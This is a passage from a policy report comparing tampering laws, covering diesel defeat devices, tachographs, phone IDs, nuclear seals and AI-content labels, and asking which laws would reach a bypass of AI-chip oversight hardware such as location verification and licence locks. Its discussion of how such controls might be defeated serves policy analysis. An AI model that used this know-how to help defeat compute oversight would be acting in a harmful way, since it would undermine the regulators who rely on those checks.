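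Companies can also promise not to sue researchers, often in a policy that invites reports of flaws. Such a promise can cover more laws than any of these government measures, because a company can give up its claims under Section 1201, computer misuse law and its terms of service at once. But the promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose software is in the same product.

| Protection | Law it covers | Who could still act against the researcher |
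|---|---|---|
| US exemption for security research | Section 1201's ban on circumvention | Anyone with a claim over tools, computer misuse or contract |
| US charging policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutions for computer misuse | State prosecutors and private companies; federal prosecutors under other laws |
| Portugal's decree, 2025 | The crimes of unauthorised access and interception | Companies suing over contract; rightsholders over circumvention |
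| Germany's draft, 2024 | The crimes of unauthorised access, interception and data alteration | Everyone, since it did not become law |
| Britain's commitment, 2025 | The Computer Misuse Act | Everyone, until Parliament changes the Act |
| A company's own promise | Whatever claims the company gives up | Prosecutors and other companies |

Researchers who test AI models have asked for this last type of promise. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also wanted companies to stop suspending these researchers' accounts, and proposed independent review of disputed cases. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

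The second request addresses the companies' control over their own platforms, which the Register of Copyrights pointed to as the obstacle when she refused an exemption for AI research later that year. A voluntary promise would help a researcher only while the company chose to keep it, and the company would normally decide what counted as good faith unless it accepted an outside reviewer.

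## How do tampering laws work when the lock serves the public?

Copyright owners choose whether to put a lock on a film or a game. Governments require other protective equipment, such as the catalyst in a truck's exhaust, the recorder in its cab or the seal on a store of uranium. A tampering law forbids people to disable or alter such required equipment, whatever it protects.

Enforcement also differs. A studio can sue someone who unlocks its film, but people who breathe the exhaust of an altered truck seldom know who altered it, so a public authority has to find the violations. The two best-documented examples of tampering laws that protect the public are the American ban on removing emission controls from vehicles and the European Union's rules on tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel.

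### Half a million diesel pickups

A modern diesel pickup cleans its exhaust with software that adjusts how the engine burns fuel, a filter that traps soot, and a catalyst that breaks down nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. An onboard diagnostic system monitors these parts and turns on a warning light if one fails.

Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act protects all of this equipment with two bans, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) quotes in full in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020). Nobody may knowingly "remove or render inoperative" a required control once the vehicle has reached its buyer. It is also illegal to make, sell or install a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to defeat such a control and the maker, seller or installer knows or should know that a customer will use it that way. Regulators call these parts defeat devices.

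Like Section 1201, the Act bans both tampering and the tools for it. But its ban on tools is easier to break, because a part can have several principal effects and only one has to be unlawful. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each defeat device. A seller of 1,000 devices faced up to $4.8 million, nearly twice the maximum statutory damages for the same number under Section 1201. The maximum penalty for tampering with a vehicle was also $4,819 for an individual, but ten times as much for a manufacturer or dealer.

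Owners call the complete removal of emission controls a "delete". A workshop replaces the filter and catalyst with a plain pipe and loads new engine software, known as a delete tune. The software keeps the warning light off although the parts are missing. In EPA's tests, deleted pickups emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as unaltered ones. Some owners wanted to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, and others wanted more power or better fuel economy.

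EPA estimated the number of deleted trucks from sales of delete tunes. The companies that made the tunes had locked them. A buyer typically had to enter a truck's identification number, and the software then worked only on that truck, so EPA could count each sale as one truck. Its records covered 45 product lines from 28 companies and gave a total of more than 550,000 trucks deleted after 2009 and before 2020, about 15 per cent of the diesel trucks that originally had certified emission controls. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, equivalent to adding 9 million unaltered diesel pickups to the road.

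DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) says this was apparently the first attempt in any country to quantify such tampering. EPA warned that the figure was not an estimate of how common tampering is. It covers only complete deletes on heavier pickups, using products EPA had found in its investigations, and EPA had no sales data for 12 further product lines. The true number could well be higher, although some buyers may never have installed what they bought. Either way, deletes became common even though the law banned both tampering and the tools for it.

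About half of the deletes were on trucks no more than three years old, so worn-out parts can't be the main explanation. Many owners seem to have wanted the controls gone from the start.

### Going after the sellers

EPA concentrates on companies that make and sell defeat devices, workshops that routinely install them and commercial fleets. It made defeat devices a national priority from the 2020 to the 2023 financial year, and in that time concluded 172 civil cases with penalties of $55.5 million, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which brought $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison. The average was about $323,000 per civil case and just over three months in prison per criminal case.

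These cases were possible because sellers advertised online and kept invoices. EPA found sales in all 50 states and about 83 per cent of counties. Individual owners were much harder to reach. EPA cannot delegate enforcement of the federal bans to the states, so it has encouraged them to use their own laws against people who drive or sell altered vehicles. Inspectors from 26 states and the District of Columbia attended EPA's training.

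The profits could be large compared with the penalties. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that disabled trucks' monitoring software over the internet for up to $4,500 each and took in $4.3 million in two years. Even if every customer paid the top price, it altered more than 950 trucks. The owner received four months in prison and a $25,000 fine, less than one per cent of the revenue.

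These figures don't measure whether enforcement reduced tampering. EPA counted the cases it won and the devices sold by the companies in those cases, but not how many owners decided against a delete or bought the software elsewhere.

A regulator also has to watch the manufacturer. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during those tests. No owner had tampered with the controls, and an inspector checking for missing parts would have found none. The deception came to light after university researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

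Testing a vehicle's exhaust can reveal cheating by either the maker or the owner. For oversight hardware, an equivalent would be comparing what the chips report with an independent sign of how much computing a site is doing, such as its electricity use.

### The end of criminal charges

Section 203 provides only for civil penalties. To bring criminal charges, prosecutors relied on another part of the Clean Air Act, which sets a prison term of up to two years for tampering with a monitoring device "required to be maintained" under the Act. They argued that a truck's diagnostic system was such a device.

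Tracy Coiteux, a repair shop owner convicted on this basis, challenged the argument on appeal in July 2025. Her lawyers said the Act does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software, so tampering with it could only be a civil violation. No court had accepted this theory, but a senior Department of Justice official found it persuasive. In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no more. According to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, the order could affect more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations.

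EPA's career lawyers disagreed with the theory, arguing in an internal memo that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use, not only when new, and that the law therefore requires the software to be maintained in several respects. The appeals court never settled the question because the government dismissed Coiteux's case while the appeal was pending.

E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* reports that the department publicly presented the change as a matter of discretion and said it might still seek civil penalties. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) calls the change an about-face because such prosecutions had increased during President Trump's first term.

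The change also helped people and companies whose cases were already over. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, a seller of vehicle parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. According to Sidley (2026), the company's law firm, the government did not oppose this. In November 2025 Trump had pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that he pardoned nine more people in July 2026. One of these pardons concerned the business that had altered trucks over the internet.

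Civil policy has changed less. In the White House memorandum *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix* (29 June 2026), Trump told EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin went further at the signing and said the agency would not pursue people for fixing their own vehicles, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump signs an executive order on automobile repairs* (2026).

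*Freedom to Fix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the memorandum added little. Since 1974, EPA has accepted repairs if the person making them has a "reasonable basis" for believing they will not worsen emissions. A delete remains illegal because it disables a truck's emissions controls rather than restoring the truck, and state tampering laws still apply. Section 1201 has no such general rule for repairs.

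A future administration could resume prosecutions because the Act has not changed, but defendants could still make Coiteux's argument. A legislature that wanted to criminalize disabling a chip's reporting software could avoid the same dispute by stating in the tampering ban itself that this is a crime, and by requiring owners to keep the software working for as long as they use the chip.

### An engine that slows down

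Many diesel catalysts need a regular supply of diesel exhaust fluid. Current American rules require a truck's engine to cut its own power if the emission system stops working, for instance because the driver has let the fluid run out. The owner then has to fix the problem to get the truck back to full speed, even if no official has noticed the fault.

In July 2026 EPA proposed replacing the power cut with an alert to the driver. Domonoske (2026), in *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules*, reports that truckers find the cuts disruptive. EPA calculated that the whole package of changes, which also loosens warranty and durability rules, would save $4,130 to $6,152 per engine.

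Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They call the power cut the primary means of ensuring compliance and expect its removal to encourage tampering. They calculate that if 2 per cent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, nitrogen oxide emissions between 2027 and 2055 would rise by 2.4 to 4.3 million tons. The groups assumed the 2 per cent figure and did not predict how many drivers would stop buying fluid.

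The power cut may also have encouraged some tampering. An honest owner's truck can lose power on a motorway because a sensor fails, while a truck with the whole system deleted avoids the power cut entirely. Designers of oversight hardware would face the same problem if a chip slowed or stopped whenever it could not send its reports. Owners could not ignore a fault, but frequent false alarms would give even law-abiding owners a reason to want the mechanism removed.

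### Tachographs

EU law limits how long lorry and coach drivers may drive before they rest, and a tachograph in the vehicle records their driving and rest times to show whether they comply. Since July 2026 the rules have also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes on international journeys, according to the European Labour Authority. Drivers and their employers can gain from cheating, because a driver who hides two hours at the wheel can deliver sooner. One old trick is to hold a magnet against the gearbox sensor, which makes the tachograph record a moving lorry as parked.

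The law forbids falsifying or destroying the records and manipulating the device in a way that could do either. It also forbids carrying equipment for doing so in the vehicle, so an officer who finds such equipment does not have to prove that the driver used it. Member states must ban people from making, advertising and selling devices intended for manipulation.

Each member state sets its own fines and prison terms. A haulage company must also be of "good repute" to hold a licence, and it can lose that licence for using a manipulation device, which EU rules list among the most serious infringements. Most American pickup owners face no comparable risk because they don't need a licence to do business.

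European Union (2024) rules protect the tachograph from design to daily use:

- **Design.** A model needs a security certificate before anyone may sell it. The manufacturer must keep testing it for flaws, at least every two years, and a certification body checks that people with publicly available knowledge can't exploit known ones.
- **Installation.** Only approved workshops may install or repair a tachograph. They seal the device and its connection to the gearbox, and each country keeps a register of the marks on its workshops' seals.
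- **Repair.** A mechanic who has to break a seal to repair the lorry must leave a written statement on board with the date, time and reason. An approved workshop has to replace the seal within seven days.
- **Inspection.** An approved workshop checks every tachograph at least once every two years.
- **On the road.** Newer tachographs can send a short, secured message to an officer's equipment as the lorry drives past. It includes the latest attempt to breach security, the longest power interruption and any conflict between different measurements of the lorry's motion.

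The roadside message resembles the attestation that oversight hardware might send to a regulator, and the EU has restricted its use. Officers may use it only to decide whether to stop and inspect a lorry, never to issue an automatic fine. They must delete the data within three hours unless the message suggests manipulation. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) describes the system as useful mainly for choosing which vehicles to check.

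Member states must check at least 3 per cent of the days that drivers work. In 2021 and 2022 they checked 4.7 per cent, or 111.7 million working days, though six countries missed the minimum, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Officers stopped nearly 3.6 million vehicles, visited 84,128 companies, and found about 3.03 million offences of all kinds.

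About 360,000 offences, or 12 per cent of the total, involved the recording equipment, up from about 200,000, or 9 per cent of a smaller total, in the previous two years. These figures include faulty tachographs as well as manipulated ones. The increase does not prove that cheating grew, because officials also visited 44 per cent more companies.

Officials found 3.81 offences per 100 working days when they checked records at a company's premises and 2.11 when they checked at the roadside. The European Commission concluded that checks at the premises are more efficient, which is probably right because an official there can compare months of records with delivery notes and fuel receipts. But officials may visit companies they already suspect, which would raise the rate even if checks at the premises were no better.

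This system needs staff, but the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081 between the two periods, and the number of devices they had for reading the records fell by more than a third.

### Phones, uranium, AI labels and 3D printers

Every mobile phone has an identity number that networks can use to block it after a theft, so thieves try to change the number. In the United Kingdom, the Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002 makes changing it without the manufacturer's consent a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The Act also covers people who supply the tools knowing or believing that the customer will use them unlawfully. India's Telecommunications Act 2023 punishes altering the number with up to three years in prison, a fine of up to five million rupees, or both. Rules made under it in 2024 also cover the hardware and software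 involved.

Police can't inspect every phone, but a network receives a phone's identifying number whenever it connects. The network can detect a number that does not exist or that appears on thousands of phones at once. A thief who copies the number of one genuine phone is harder to spot. Phone theft statistics do not isolate the effect of these laws, partly because makers have since added locks that let owners disable a stolen phone remotely.

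Nuclear safeguards involve far fewer sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras in sealed cases. Each seal has unique markings that let an inspector tell whether someone has opened or replaced it, but it is not meant to be unbreakable.

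National laws punish interference with this equipment. Canada's Nuclear Safety and Control Act, for example, makes it an offence to alter or misuse equipment that serves the country's international obligations, unless a licence or regulation permits it. Such a law can deter a plant's manager or staff, but not a government that wants the equipment gone. In December 2002 North Korea openly removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The agency knew at once, but any remedy depended on diplomacy. A treaty on computing power would have the same weakness if it relied on each government to prosecute tampering at home.

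Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both with a visible or audible notice and with data hidden in the file. The rules ban anyone from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding these labels, and from supplying others with tools or services for doing so. They set no penalties of their own and refer to other laws instead. Platforms must check files for the hidden data. But if someone removes a label cleanly, the file may look like any other unlabelled file, so a missing label is much weaker evidence of tampering than a broken seal.

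Some American state bills of 2026 would require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, but they differ in whom they would punish. Washington's House Bill 2321, as introduced, targeted companies that make and sell printers, and required a block that even a technically skilled user could not defeat. California's Assembly Bill 2047, as introduced, would also have made it a misdemeanour for a person to disable or circumvent the block. Many hobbyists build their own printers or install free software on them, so the California bill would affect people who have no interest in guns. Nobody routinely inspects home printers, so the police would probably learn of a disabled block only after finding a printed gun.

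### Comparing the conditions

The table covers the laws already in force.

| Equipment | Are tools banned? | Penalty | How bypasses come to light | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission controls, US | Yes | Civil fines for each act or device; no new criminal cases since January 2026 | Sellers' invoices, tips, tests of products | 172 civil and 17 criminal cases, 2020–2023; over 550,000 trucks deleted in the decade before |
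| Tachographs, EU | Yes, including carrying them | Set by each country; possible loss of licence | Workshop inspections, company and roadside checks, remote messages | About 360,000 equipment offences in 2021–2022, including faults |
| Phone identity numbers, UK and India | Yes | Up to five years (UK) or three years (India) | Networks' records, police searches | Effect not isolated from that of other anti-theft measures |
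| Nuclear seals and cameras | Varies by country | Varies by country | Inspectors examine seals and recordings | Open removal by North Korea, 2002 |
| Labels on AI-made content, China | Yes | Under other laws | Platforms check files for hidden data | In force only since September 2025 |

Banning the tools does not seem to be enough, since the American law bans them and owners still removed the emission controls from more than half a million trucks. The stricter systems add routine inspection. European officials can visit a haulage company and ask for its records, and IAEA inspectors return to the same sites to check their seals. Many American pickup owners never have to show anyone that their emission controls are still there, and software that hides the missing parts from the truck's diagnostics can defeat a simple electronic test.

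Governments can inspect more closely when there are fewer owners. The IAEA can know each of its roughly 1,300 sites individually. European authorities can't do that with millions of lorries, so they check a sample of working days and use companies' past offences to choose whom to visit. Large data centres would be closer to the nuclear case if the rules covered only big clusters of chips. Extending the rules to every powerful chip in an office or home would make enforcement more like the attempt to police pickups.

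A visible market in tampering tools helps investigators, mainly in cases against sellers. The EPA could count trucks with deleted emissions controls because each copy of the software customers bought was tied to one truck, whereas a magnet used to falsify tachograph readings leaves no such record. A company with thousands of chips might have its own engineers write the bypass, leaving no sale to trace.

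Incentives to tamper also differ. Removing a truck's emissions controls saves its owner money or adds power for years, and a haulier who hides driving hours gains on every trip. The manager of a nuclear plant normally gains nothing by breaking a seal, so the lack of a motive may explain good compliance there as much as the inspections do. Someone who wanted to train a forbidden AI model in secret could have a much stronger motive than any of them.

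Because the laws differ in several ways at once, comparing their records cannot separate the effects of inspection, the number of owners and the size of the penalty. EPA's 15 per cent is a share of trucks and the European offence rates are shares of working days, so those figures cannot show which law works better. The evidence includes measurements of pollution from altered trucks and rates of detected offences, but no measurement of how much tampering any of these laws prevented.

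The American change of policy in 2026 could help test whether penalties and inspections deter deletes. If deletes became more common after the threat of prison disappeared, but rose less in states that inspect diesel vehicles strictly, that would be evidence that both do. Researchers would need to count altered trucks directly, for example by measuring exhaust at the roadside, before and after January 2026. EPA's earlier figure would be a poor baseline because it came from the records of sellers it had already investigated.

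## Which existing laws would reach a bypass of computation-oversight hardware?

Tampering laws for emission controls and tachographs protect equipment that a statute already requires. No American statute yet requires a data-centre chip to report its location or what it computes, so no tampering law protects such a function. Punishing a bypass today would mean relying on laws written for other purposes, mainly copyright and export control. In December 2026 Congress was close to enacting the Chip Security Act, which would require some means of detecting smuggled AI chips.

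### Five mechanisms

Location verification is the closest to general use. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is still near Singapore, but a late reply does not prove that the chip is in China.

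In 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool uses data from the servers as well as signal delay. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but the largest AI data centres each hold more than that.

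Workload attestation would show what a chip has been doing. Recent AI chips can already sign a statement about their identity and firmware. It is much harder to prove that a chip spent last month answering customers' questions rather than training a new model, and researchers are still working on ways to do this without exposing the owner's data.

A chip could also need a licence to run, such as a signed message that expires unless a regulator or the maker renews it. James Petrie's 2025 paper *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of independent licence checks in each chip, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one.

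Training a large model takes thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, so limits on linking chips could restrict it. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper for the research organisation RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip communicates at full speed only with a preset group of other chips. The group would be big enough for ordinary work but too small for the largest training runs.

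All four depend on keys or circuits that the owner could attack physically, so some designs add an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one erases its keys when someone tries to open it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It proposes putting a separate processor beside each AI chip to monitor how the owner uses the chip, and enclosing the two together.

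| Mechanism | What a bypass would defeat | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The link between a signed reply and one particular chip | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Workload attestation | The match between the report and the real computation | Chips can vouch for their identity and firmware; proof of workload is at the research stage |
| Licence to run | The chip's refusal to work without current permission | Published designs |
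| Limits on linking | The cap on how many chips can work as one | Nvidia sold chips with slower links in 2022 to meet an export rule; preset groups exist only as a design |
| Enclosure | The evidence of opening, or the erasure of keys | Common in the small security modules that banks use; unproven around large, hot AI chips |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed ways of checking compliance with an international AI agreement. They thought states could eventually combine several independent methods, but found that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested.

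### The mining limiter, 2021–2022

The chipmaker Nvidia has already tried to restrict one kind of computation on hardware it sold to the public. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to keep this one for gamers and sell miners a separate product. The limiter relied on the chip, its firmware and the driver software checking one another.

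The next month Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the driver without the restriction. In May Nvidia revised the card and extended the limiter to other models. By August independent mining programs had recovered about 70 per cent of full speed on the limited cards. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed, about fifteen months after the launch and a year after the revision.

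The limiter worked the same way on a very large number of cards, so one program could unlock them all. The limiter still cost miners part of their income for a year when mining was very profitable. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, which removed the reason for both the lock and the bypass. A restriction on AI chips could also be useful for a while without being unbreakable, but demand for AI computing shows no sign of ending that way.

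Nvidia is not known to have sued anyone over the bypass, and Section 1201 would have been a poor basis for a suit. The limited cards ran every program, including mining programs, but did one calculation slowly. That makes it hard to identify a copyrighted work that the limiter kept anyone from accessing.

### Could copyright law protect the lock?

Firmware is a computer program, so copyright normally protects it, and a lock that controls access to it can fall under Section 1201(a).

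But the ban does not apply when the copyright owner authorises the bypass, so it does not cover much of what an oversight lock would restrict. Suppose a lock stops a chip from taking part in training runs above a certain size. The company that wrote the training program owns it and can give itself permission to run it. The chip's maker can complain only about access to its own firmware and the software it supplies with the chip.

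Whether the lock controls access to the firmware depends largely on whether the firmware is encrypted. If an owner can read the firmware's code without passing the lock, she has a strong defence under *Lexmark*. The maker would have a better claim if it encrypted the firmware and had the chip decrypt it only when a valid licence is present.

If the lock passes that test, liability depends on whether the court requires a link between the bypass and copyright infringement. In the Ninth Circuit, decrypting the firmware without permission would be illegal whatever the owner's purpose. In a court that followed the Federal Circuit, an owner who only wanted to hide a training run would have a good defence.

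The maker would have a better argument in such a court if the bypass involved installing altered firmware. Altering a program normally means copying and adapting it, and copyright reserves those rights to the copyright holder. The chip's owner could reply that Section 117 of the copyright title lets the owner of a copy adapt a program when this is an essential step in using it with a machine. Makers often license firmware instead of selling copies, partly to prevent that defence.

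| What the bypass does | If no nexus is required | If a nexus is required |
|---|---|---|
| Stops or falsifies reports, where the firmware is readable | Probably no violation, since the lock controls access to nothing | The same |
| Runs encrypted firmware without the licence that unlocks it | Violation | Probably no violation if nobody copies the code unlawfully |
| Decrypts the firmware and installs an altered version | Violation | Possible violation, depending on Section 117 and the maker's licence |
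| Opens an enclosure | Probably no violation, unless the enclosure is part of what keeps the code locked | Probably no violation |

The same answers would largely apply to an engineer who sold the bypass as a service, under the ban on trafficking.

Even a clear violation of Section 1201 might not help a regulator much. The right to sue would normally belong to the chip's maker, which might not want to sue a customer who buys thousands of chips a year. The regulator's own complaint would be that it could not enforce its rules, and no court has accepted that as an injury under Section 1201. If the maker secretly helped the customer or gave permission, there would be no circumvention. Section 1201 would therefore not protect a regulator against a manufacturer that behaved as Volkswagen did.

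Statutory damages are also small relative to the price of the hardware. Suppose a company bypasses the lock on 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. At the maximum of $2,500 for each act of circumvention, it would owe $25 million, about 8 per cent of the $300 million it spent on the chips. Criminal prosecution would be a more serious threat, and federal prosecutors can bring charges without the maker's cooperation. A business that bypassed the lock to train a commercial model would probably be acting for "commercial advantage". Prosecutors would still have to prove that the lock was an access control and that the company acted wilfully.

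### Penalties for breaking export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 carries much heavier penalties. It lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending listed goods abroad and for moving them from one foreign country to another. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and prosecutors need not show that the defendant acted for gain. In a civil case, the department does not have to prove wilfulness. It can impose about $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the same 10,000 chips, twice the value is $600 million. The department can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from receiving American exports.

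These penalties cover exporting without a licence, breaking a licence's conditions, helping someone else do either, and dealing in goods while knowing of a violation. They also cover false statements to the department and any act intended to evade the controls. The Act does not mention disabling a device, so the penalties apply to a bypass only if it is part of one of these violations.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia disables location reporting on a rack of chips and then ships it to China without a licence. The shipment is a violation by itself, and disabling the reports is good evidence that the company acted wilfully. If the company disables the reports but leaves the chips where they are, it has violated the Act only if its licence required the reports or if prosecutors can prove that it was preparing to evade the rules. A company in Texas that disables the reports on chips in its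 own data centre and leaves them there has exported nothing, so the Act would not normally apply.

Prosecutors already use these laws in smuggling cases that involve no electronic lock. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. The case involved Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, and other defendants allegedly relabelled chips with the name of a fake company. Location checks would make such a scheme easier to detect because they measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal, which relabelling does not change.

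A Chinese company can also get around the controls without smuggling, by renting restricted chips in another country over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules meant to prevent this. As Martin reports, the rules also require licences for exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The department could add a condition to each new licence that forbids disabling location checks.

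### False reports and broken contracts

Other laws would apply to particular kinds of bypass. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime carrying up to five years in prison. A company that made its chips report a false location could be guilty if it submitted the reports to the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that records from Fleet Intelligence already feed into audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A chip that stops reporting is a harder case, because silence is not usually a false statement unless the company had a duty to report.

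Prosecutors used the wire fraud statute to punish the sale of Avaya's licence keys, but it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. It therefore covers a customer who cheats a maker out of licence fees, but is hard to apply to one who deceives a regulator, because the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a state's unissued gambling licences were not its property for mail fraud purposes. The federal computer fraud statute would seldom help either, because a chip's owner can generally authorise access to it, though not to somebody else's verification server.

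Contracts are already in use. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced an expanded compliance programme that will require cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence if they rent out NVIDIA chips. A company that switched the tool off would risk losing its supply of chips, which could matter more than a fine. But NVIDIA chooses the terms and decides whether to enforce them, and they do not bind a smuggler who buys the chips from someone else.

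### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to have location verification before export. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence authorisation bill.

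| Subject | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What satisfies it | Location verification on the product | Site audits, a reliable company's attestations, timed signals or another method the Commerce Department accepts |
| Reports of tampering | Licence holders must report credible information promptly | The department may require reports |
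| Effect of a violation | No clause | Counts as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act |
| Later studies | Preventing tampering, verifying workloads, changing how illicitly acquired chips function | Preventing tampering; the other two subjects are gone |
| Chips in the United States | Covered only when exported | Expressly outside the section's requirements |

The June text covers data-centre chips and focuses on whether they have reached a "destination of concern", which includes any country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could vary the requirements by region and company, or waive them if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met. Little in the text concerns what a chip computes, particularly now that it no longer includes the study of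 workload verification.

A company might also comply without installing any lock. If the department accepts regular site audits, a company would cheat by deceiving the auditor, for instance by moving chips between sites before a visit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) made this criticism of the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which called for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, pointed out that nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. The June text still uses the word "periodic", although the department could presumably require surprise visits in its regulations.

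The June text says that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The same list covers location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. An attempt to require any of these under the bill would therefore face an obvious legal challenge. But the clause only limits how the bill may be read and is not a general ban, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

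Requiring a licence for a chip to run and limiting how chips can be linked together both work by hindering what a chip can do, so the bill would not require either. It mainly supports checking where a chip is and who has it.

### Is tampering itself an offence?

Neither the 2025 Senate bill nor the June 2026 amendment explicitly forbids anyone to disable or deceive a chip security mechanism. Both mention tampering only as something to report, study or prevent. The committee text that Rehman discusses has the same general structure, with requirements for exported chips and for the department.

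The June text would allow tampering to be punished indirectly, by treating a violation of the section, or of any regulation, order or licence issued under it, as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. If the Commerce Department prohibited disabling the mechanism, either by rule or as a condition of each licence, tampering abroad could carry up to 20 years in prison. Officials could then change what counts as a crime by rewording the rule or the licences, without a vote in Congress.

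A defendant could question whether the department had the power to make such a rule. The 2025 bill required chips to have location verification "before" export, which does not address what the buyer does afterwards. The June text requires an exported chip "to be secured by" a mechanism that allows reliable verification. That wording suggests a lasting duty, since a disabled mechanism cannot verify anything. But for the enhanced mechanisms the department may add later, the text refers to "the time the product is exported". The dispute would resemble the one over whether the Clean Air Act requires anyone to maintain a diesel truck's monitoring software.

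The reporting duty has become weaker since 2025. Under the June text, the department may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering, but people must first have reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This delay avoids many reports about faults such as broken network cables, though it also gives smugglers time to act. However, a failed check can now trigger a report without evidence of tampering, whereas the 2025 bill required "credible information".

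Both texts also call for an estimate of what it would cost to tamper with chips "at-scale". For an order of 10,000 chips, a method that costs $1 million to develop but then works on every chip adds $100 per chip, while another method might need $5,000 of skilled labour on each one. If smuggled chips sell for a few thousand dollars more than legal ones, only the first method leaves the smuggler a profit. The 2025 bill set a deadline for the estimate of one year after enactment. The June text allows two years, by which time the main requirement would already have been in force for a year.

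### Supporters, chipmakers and the December defence bill

Supporters argue that the United States can't enforce export limits if it loses track of the goods. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants any chip that leaves the country "tagged" to show where it goes. The 2025 bill also offered exporters a benefit, stating that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to allies.

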